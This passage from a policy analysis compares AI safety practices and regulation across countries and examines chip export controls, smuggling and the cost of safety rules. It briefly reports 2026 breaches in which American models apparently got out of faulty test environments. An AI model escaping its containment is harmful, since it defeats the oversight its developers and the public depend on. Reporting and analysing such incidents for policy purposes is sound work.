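But the index partly measures how much a company discloses. The reviewers use public information and a company survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. A company that tests carefully and publishes nothing would still get a poor grade. A developer that must satisfy a regulator also has less need to publish its own promises, and FLI itself suggested in the earlier edition that China's stricter national rules might explain why Chinese companies do badly on Western measures of self-governance and transparency.

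The index's rankings also don't group neatly by country. The three Chinese developers came fifth, sixth and eighth out of nine in July. Two of them ranked above Elon Musk's American company xAI, which came seventh with an F. France's Mistral came last, although it objected that the index doesn't suit a company that releases open models.

Chinese institutions have begun to write their own frontier-risk policies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. But the framework does not bind the developers closest to the frontier, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is not one of them.

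The known breaches of 2026 came from American laboratories, but they are weak evidence of which country is more careful. American models are better at hacking, so they are more likely to get out of a faulty test environment, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their failures. A Chinese developer with equally weak containment might have had no incident yet, or might have had one and not disclosed it.

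On the published evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more care over dangerous capabilities than any Chinese developer. This claim does not extend to American developers in general, but it still helps the case for an American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI were also the furthest ahead in mid-2026. However, the standard is low. FLI gave none of the nine companies an A in any category and called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

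### Have democracies retreated from safety?

Kraus argued in August 2025 that leading countries had come to give AI safety less priority. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, drew up a code of conduct under which AI developers would test their models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Over the same period, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was given the new task of guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, and the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing a federal law to replace them.

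Kraus blames much of this on the Trump administration, competition with China, lobbying and AI's commercial success. But his most telling example, France, predates Trump's return to office. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and called for self-regulation, so that European companies could compete. In the meantime, the French developer Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, had warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. If France is typical, a country may become less keen on strict rules once it has its own developer to protect, so the EU's current strictness may not show how it would behave in the lead.

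One reply is that counting mentions of "safety" measures the wrong thing. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) cites the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that Republicans might focus on catastrophic risk more sharply than Democrats, who had bundled it with a range of social issues. Britain's institute fits this reading, since it dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work when it changed its name but kept testing for dangerous capabilities.

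Kraus also acknowledged that American states were still passing laws, and that exception has since grown. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California, New York and Illinois then enacted their frontier laws. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Crowell & Moring think the breaches helped prompt the wave of state legislation, though Illinois's governor had signed its law a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

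Some US policy has also moved toward looser rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a version that removes many safety and testing requirements, according to the privacy group EPIC (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

Companies have retreated most clearly in their own policies. FLI found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. It warned that this puts pressure on other companies to lower their standards. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic, the company with the best grade, would no longer pause development because of inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant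 lead over a competitor. Supporters of the proposal could cite this as evidence, since it implies that a large lead would leave room for caution. It also means that the most careful developer has made its strongest commitment depend on being ahead.

Kraus was therefore right about diplomacy, and later events have supported his view of voluntary commitments. He was too pessimistic about legislation, although most of the new American law requires disclosure and would not have stopped the companies from dropping their red lines. The voluntary promises failed first, which is a reason to put less weight on the White House Accord until outside auditors have reported under it.

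### Who scores well on both capability and caution?

No jurisdiction both leads AI development and has strong safety norms. The United States comes closest, because its best developers are ahead of everyone else's in capability and have the best published safety practices. But only particular American companies are this careful. The lead among American developers changes hands every few weeks, and if it passed to xAI, the United States would still be in front, with a leading developer that the Future of Life Institute gave an F. No federal law would make up for that developer's weaker safety practices.

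China is second in capability. Its government requires approval before a public launch and could extend that system to cover dangerous capabilities, but so far has used it mostly to control content. The United States lacks the EU's enforceable duties and Britain's long-standing public testing programme, but neither the EU nor Britain has a frontier developer of its own. European law does cover American models on the European market, so those are the most closely supervised frontier models.

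The American position could change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. The bill would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto, to become law.

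## Do strict rules drive the work elsewhere?

Strict rules in one country push some work into others, but companies and laboratories rarely relocate. Two well-studied cases are American limits on stem cell funding and on satellite exports. In both, most of the people and factories stayed in the United States, but some work went to foreign competitors and research partners, and some customers bought elsewhere. The AI safety rules that American states have passed so far probably cost a frontier developer too little to cause even those losses. Rules that imposed long delays could cost far more.

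### What can move and what stays

Work can leave a country in several ways. A company can move its staff and equipment abroad, investors can back the next company somewhere with looser rules, or a foreign competitor can win customers that the regulated company can no longer serve.

Money crosses borders easily, but data centres take years to build and need chips and electricity that few places can supply. A developer doesn't have to be near its data centre, though. Engineers in San Francisco can train a model on chips in Texas, so they could easily avoid a rule that covered only training runs inside California. Researchers are harder to move as a group, because they want to be near each other and near employers, and employers want to be near them.

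A rule is harder to escape by relocating if it depends on where a company sells rather than where it is based. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. To escape the bill, a developer that moved to Texas would also have had to give up its Californian customers.

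The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the international version of this, in which companies around the world often follow European Union rules even where no law requires it. In her account, this happens when the market is too big to abandon and the regulator is willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and making one product for the whole world must be cheaper than making a separate European version.

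Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the EU's draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules everywhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act, and expected the de facto effect mainly among large American technology companies whose products the Act would class as high-risk.

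Frontier models only partly meet Bradford's last condition. Training is so expensive that few developers would train a second model just for Europe, so a rule about training could affect users everywhere. But filtering a chatbot's answers only in Europe costs much less than training a second model. A developer can also avoid the European rules by not releasing a model there.

### The stem cell limits of 2001

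Scientists at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but extracting them destroyed the embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, which are self-renewing populations of cells. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but had to keep that work separate from federally funded work. The restriction mattered because the federal government funded 63% of American academic research.

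Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, looked for signs that the work was moving abroad. They found 132 articles, published between November 1998 and the end of 2004, whose authors had used or derived the cells. From 2002, teams outside the United States published significantly more than American ones. But American institutions kept entering the field, and made up 21 of the 50 that published their first such article in 2004. The gap also doesn't show how much American scientists would have published without the restriction.

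To estimate that, *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries* (Levine, 2008) compared stem cell research with fields the policy did not affect, including RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that also dates from 1998. Levine collected articles that cited the founding paper in each field, and articles that cited 50 other leading biology papers from the same year.

| Articles up to 2006 that cite | Number of articles | American share |
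|---|---|---|
| The first human embryonic stem cell paper | 1,112 | 36% |
| The first RNA interference paper | 1,951 | 47% |
| 50 other leading papers from 1998 | 19,096 | 46% |

The United States was therefore about ten percentage points below its usual share. Singapore's share of stem cell research was 8.8 times its share of the general set, and Israel's was 6.5 times. Both countries allowed scientists to create new cell lines and funded the work. Levine found that the countries doing worst tended to have had long, unresolved policy debates, even if their rules had since become permissive.

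Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked the effect year by year. They started with 16 important stem cell papers and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each one. Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the second field to estimate what would have happened in the first. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect = (US growth / foreign growth in stem cells) / (US growth / foreign growth in RNA interference)

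If American citations doubled in stem cells while foreign ones quadrupled, and both tripled in RNA interference, the result would be one half. American stem cell research would then be 50% below the expected level.

The shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 taken alone, it was no longer statistically detectable. Bush announced his policy only in August 2001, and research usually took six months to a year to reach publication, so much of that year's shortfall must have come from uncertainty about what the new president would do. This fits Levine's finding about unresolved debates.

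The recovery was almost complete at the top 25 American universities but only partial elsewhere. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, which suggests that some scientists kept working by finding partners in countries with looser rules.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) disputes that American research suffered overall. It counts 1,847 stem cell publications up to 2010 and finds an American share of 34%, the same as in RNA interference. It also finds that work shifted within the country towards states that funded it, and that California produced 30% of American publications. Some of the disagreement comes from timing, because only 42 of the 1,847 publications appeared in the first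 five years, so even a severe early fall hardly affects the total.

The recovery may not have lasted. *The Race Is On* (DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, 2012) found that American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010, and fell in the final year. According to Vakili and colleagues, scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil had told an earlier researcher that American reluctance gave them an opportunity.

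Stricter national rules seem to have had a larger effect. Ten countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained, including Germany and Japan, produced 25% of the research on RNA interference but only 11% of the research on stem cells. These countries are a closer parallel to an AI safety law than the United States is, because American biologists could avoid the funding limit by finding other money, whereas an AI law binds a developer whoever is paying. But a frontier AI developer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, so far fewer countries could take over its work than could take over stem cell research.

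### Satellites under arms-export rules

The satellite case shows the effect of strict rules when customers can easily buy from someone else. In 1999, the United States put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules for exporting weapons. Congress ordered this after American companies allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed, which could also have helped its missile programme. American manufacturers then needed State Department licences even for sales to allies. Foreign manufacturers needed American permission to sell any satellite that contained even one controlled American part.

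The American share of the market then fell, although estimates of how much vary widely. The US Commerce Department's figures appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Other estimates come from Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006), the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* and an article in Breaking Defense.

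| Source | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Satellite Today | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% |
| Los Angeles Times | 75% (1999) | 45% (2000) |
| Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (2008) |

Estimates of lost sales differ just as much. An industry association quoted by Breaking Defense estimated them at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security put them at $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006.

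The French manufacturer Alcatel was one of the companies that benefited. Satellite Today reports that its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. It advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts and so could be launched on Chinese rockets. The Space Review notes that Chinese operators switched from satellites subject to the American rules to European ones, though it doesn't attribute the whole American decline to the rules.

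Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the rules did much less damage than people think. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, often at least three years after the customer orders it, so many satellites in the early figures were ordered before the rules changed. No ITAR-free satellite went up on a Chinese rocket until 2005. The American decline also coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted satellite companies such as Iridium and Globalstar. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69%, while the rules were still in force.

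Hoffner is persuasive about the early figures. A rule from 1999 can't explain most of a 30-point fall in 2000 if customers had ordered those satellites years earlier. The recovery in the American share is also hard to reconcile with permanent damage, although it might have risen further without the rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, which covered 2009 to 2012, provides better evidence of harm. It had replies from 995 organisations that exported space products or services. In the results, which Hoffner reproduces, 22.5% reported that foreign customers had avoided American parts or designed them out of their products, and 1.9% had moved production or research abroad. Companies wanted looser rules and so had a reason to exaggerate, which makes the small number of relocations more convincing. Among universities that used the export system, 28% had changed their research spending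 because of the rules, compared with 9% of commercial organisations.

The satellite rules restricted sales but not what companies could build at home, so they are an imperfect model for a safety law. But they show that a country can keep its companies and still lose business if a capable competitor works under looser rules. In AI, that competitor would most likely be Chinese.

### A pause that crossed borders

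Other countries sometimes adopt a restraint instead of exploiting it. In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that the experiments might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. Berg's group had no authority over foreign laboratories, but scientists abroad largely complied, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its researchers to stop.

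The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976, and Britain and other countries set up their own controls.

Some work still moved abroad. The American guidelines required the highest level of containment for cloning human genes, so in 1978 a Harvard team went to Porton Down, a high-security laboratory in England, to try to clone the human insulin gene. The team went there to comply with the guidelines, since Porton Down had the required equipment.

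The pause had several advantages that an AI rule would lack. It was short, the scientists had proposed it themselves, and little commercial money was at stake. Researchers in different countries knew one another and published in the same journals, so anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble getting credit for the result. An AI company that broke a similar pause could keep its methods secret and still sell the product.

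### How much would safety rules cost an AI leader?

Even if no developer moves, rules could shrink a country's lead by making development more expensive. Scott Alexander estimated this cost on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, using California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three centre on disclosure and testing.

Alexander put METR's annual budget at $5 million and that of Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests models, at $15 million. He assumed that similar testing would cost OpenAI $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He allowed another 1% for future rules on outside audits and on verifying where chips are.

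He then applied this to a ten-to-one American compute advantage. If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less training, and the advantage falls to 10 / 1.02, or about 9.8 to one.

The earlier formula for turning compute into time, leaving aside better methods, shows how much of the lead this would cost.

| Increase in training cost | Compute advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
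| 2% | 9.8 to one | 5 days |
| 10% | 9.1 to one | 25 days |
| 100% | 5 to one | 6 months |

The last row shows a possibility Alexander raises himself, that ten rules might each cost 10%. He thinks actual proposals would cost far less. He points out that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about two to one, a far greater loss than any safety rule he considers would cause.

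His estimate depends heavily on the size of the training budget. For a developer spending $1 billion on a model, $25 million of testing would add 2.5% to the cost, not counting staff time or delays. Fixed costs like this are hardest on smaller developers, which is one reason to reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as California does.

Delay is the weaker part of the calculation. The 1% includes some delay, but Alexander doesn't say how much or how he converted time into money. By the formula above, stopping development for a month would shrink the lead as much as a 12% increase in training costs. Waiting a month before release would shrink the lead in models less if the developer kept training the next model in the meantime. So the calculation supports the claim that disclosure and testing rules are cheap, but it can't show that a law requiring developers to stop development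 would be.

Alexander also argues that safety rules might lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to copy those models. Rules that prevented a disaster could also spare the industry the much harsher reaction that would follow one. His 9.8 figure includes neither benefit, and both are hard to measure.

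Alexander is more worried about rules for the businesses that use AI. Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, required schools, hospitals and companies to assess whether the AI systems they used for decisions discriminated against anyone. He thought it could discourage small organisations from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete hardest in everyday use.

### Have AI developers moved or withheld products?

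It is easier to document companies withholding products from places with strict rules than moving their laboratories out of them. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the licence barred companies based in the EU from using them directly, though Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on them. Apple Intelligence features reached European iPhones the same month, about five months after their American launch. Apple had blamed the delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that has little to do with AI safety.

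Most leading developers have stayed in the European market and accepted its rules. In mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are some evidence for the Brussels effect, but they don't prove that the companies have changed how they work in America.

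Venture capitalists kept investing heavily in California's AI companies in 2026, after the state's frontier law took effect, so rules this light did not drive them away. They might react differently to a law that could halt a training run, such as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. But a developer that left the United States would have to give up American customers or remain subject to any rule that covered sales to them. It would also need American permission to take its most advanced chips to many of the countries it might move to.

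Customers can leave far more easily, because a business that uses an American model online can often switch to a Chinese open-weight one within days. Some American start-ups have already switched to save money. If safety rules made American models much more expensive or slower to arrive, more customers would probably switch, leaving American developers with less revenue to spend on the next model.

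## Can chips and know-how be kept from rivals?

Export controls have kept China short of AI chips, but Chinese companies still get access to many. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries, and in 2026 the US government licensed the sale of several hundred thousand chips to China. Knowledge is even harder to contain because rivals can copy methods and finished models, and export controls do little to stop them.

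### Where the supply of chips can be cut off

At each stage of making an advanced AI chip, very few companies can do the work. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it that deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

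A country that loses access to any of these suppliers can't replace them quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. All the suppliers are based in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. The US government also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, so it can require TSMC to get an American licence for a chip that never enters the United States.

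### What the controls cover

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips to stay within the limits. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density (processing power relative to chip size), which restricted the H800 too. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the 2023 rules also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch indirect shipments and widened the equipment controls, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch ones. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its EUV chip-making machines to China, and the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024.

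The rules on equipment have tightened fairly steadily, while the rules on finished chips have been tightened and loosened by turns. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but it has the same raw processing power as an H100 and more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia can sell China at most half as many chips as it sells to American customers, buyers must follow compliance procedures, an independent tester in the United States must check the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff.

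Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of more than 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number that chipmakers had asked to sell (Goel (2026), *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). If all had reached China, they would have added at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than the central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The vetting seems to have been uneven. Alibaba received approval for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*), but another approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address where the New York Times found an empty building (Cybernews, *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*).

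It isn't clear how many of the licensed chips arrived, and Beijing held some of them back. China approved the first deliveries in August, case by case, and required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. That number seems inconsistent with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, enough to pay for only about 80,000 at $30,000 each. Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips by mid-November and hadn't said why.

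### Renting chips abroad

For several years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent enough to run a modest service but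 far too few to train a rival to the best American models. Sellers must also find out who the data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

The rule gives data centres that already supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American-owned and approved buyers. The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own advanced chip and have a foreign factory produce it.

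The rule had effects within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers, and that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips. But the rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese developer could therefore still try to rent compute from an American data centre, whose American owner could at least see who the customer was and cut off access.

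### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's compute and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Epoch AI made the estimate from both ends of the trade. On the supply side, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases, one involving $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. It then allowed for false claims, for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody had noticed.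 In simplified form,

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

If half the alleged chips reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled would be 564,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate based on these investigations is about 530,000. Epoch AI also multiplied the number of dealers in China by how many chips each was likely to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

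The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based its central figure of a quarter partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With the same simplified formula, a rate of 80% would give a total of about 176,000, and 10% would give 1.4 million. But other evidence suggests that smuggling is large. Epoch AI found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cited news reports of tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024 alone.

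Smuggling on this scale considerably reduces the American lead. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes an Institute for Progress projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. If smuggling continued at its earlier rate, the United States would add ten times as much.

### Restricted chips in China and the Megaspeed investigation

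In November 2026, Chinese organisations were still planning to use restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company filings and found over $3 billion of projects designed around the chips, according to The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The sum includes buildings, power systems and projects that may never open, so it is a poor measure of how many chips arrived. The article also cites the research firm IDC's estimate that Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia says the controls have in effect shut it out of the Chinese data centre market.

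Some restricted chips have reached buyers the controls were meant to exclude. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought only two H200s, for its management school. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on an American blacklist since 2001. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* reports that it also signed five contracts to rent computing power from Chinese companies that had H200s and other Nvidia processors. Once chips are inside China, an American blacklist does little to stop one Chinese organisation from renting them to another.

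The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to trace chips even when investigators know where to look. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US government confirmed on 16 November 2026 that it was investigating the company, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Commerce Department had opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department allowed these shipments. Megaspeed denies diverting chips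 to China illegally, and no court has ruled on the case.

Enforcement has been small compared with the trade. American prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations, and Alexander puts the Commerce Department's enforcement budget at about $50 million a year. A smuggler moving $2.5 billion of servers handles 50 times that amount. More inspectors would help, and so would chips that report their location, because missing chips would be easier to notice.

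Nvidia has begun to screen buyers more strictly. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company more than halved the list of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips. It has since told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A cloud company could meet that condition and still earn nearly half its revenue in China.

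### Do controls help China make its own chips?

Opponents of the controls argue that removing the strongest competitor from the Chinese market gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument while lobbying for H200 sales. Chinese analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times point instead to demand for affordable AI services, which they think could speed up the shift to domestic chips. They also accept that tighter controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

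China's production of AI chips is still small. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

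Huawei's output could still grow while its share falls. If Nvidia produced 100 units in 2026 and its output grew 2.5-fold each year, the recent pace for AI chips as a whole, it would produce 625 units in 2028. If Huawei's output fell from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent over the same period, it would still rise by about half, from 4 units to about 6, but Huawei would be much further behind. Chinese companies can therefore report real progress, and domestic chips can take a growing share of the Chinese market, while the country's total compute falls further behind America's.

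The production figures can't show how much China would have invested in chips without the controls, so they don't disprove the self-sufficiency argument. But they suggest that controls on chips and controls on equipment work differently. Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei more customers, while blocking EUV machines and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. The self-sufficiency argument is therefore a reasonable objection to banning only chip sales, but a weaker one to restricting equipment as well.

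Alexander replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, because its leaders don't want to depend on foreign industry. If American companies sold it chips, it would use them and keep developing its own. China's response to the United States' offer of H200s in 2026 supports his view: it limited how many could enter, partly to protect demand for domestic processors. He expects China to solve its chip shortage eventually, probably in the 2030s, so even if he is right, the controls delay China by a limited number of years.

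Some also claim that scarcity forces Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s for 2,788,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which would cost $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Gregory Allen, a researcher who testified to the House science committee, pointed out that this covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments. He saw some merit in the view that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the conclusion that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 limits, so DeepSeek's success partly reflects a weakness in the first version of the rules. Alexander adds that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones when all the chips are counted properly.

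### How know-how gets out

Developers learn from one another's papers, code and conference talks. Barnett collects estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Nobody has measured how much of this progress spreads through publication. American and Chinese developers seem to have about equally efficient methods, which suggests that most important ideas reach both countries fairly quickly.

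Leading American developers already publish much less about training than they did a few years ago. Secrecy has a limit, though, because rivals can learn from a product that an approach works even when its maker doesn't explain it. That may be how DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 so quickly. Governments could go further and restrict research itself. Barnett thinks this is more feasible because so few people can advance the frontier that officials could track them and interview them about their work. Researchers could still move to countries that refused to cooperate, and the restrictions might prevent outsiders from checking whether a method is safe.

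**Open weights.** A follower that downloads an open-weight model gets the results of someone else's training. It can study the model, train it further or use it to generate training data, and the developer can't take it back. This matters less to the American lead over China than it used to, because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. But open-weight models still spread capabilities to everyone else, including people in countries that couldn't have trained such a model.

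In January 2025, the US government introduced an export control on model weights, described in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not open models. The government soon said it wouldn't enforce the wider rule that included this control, and formally withdrew that rule in November 2026. Even a stricter American rule wouldn't directly control whether a Chinese developer publishes its weights. Developers can themselves limit what rivals gain from published weights by testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and keeping the weights private if it has them.

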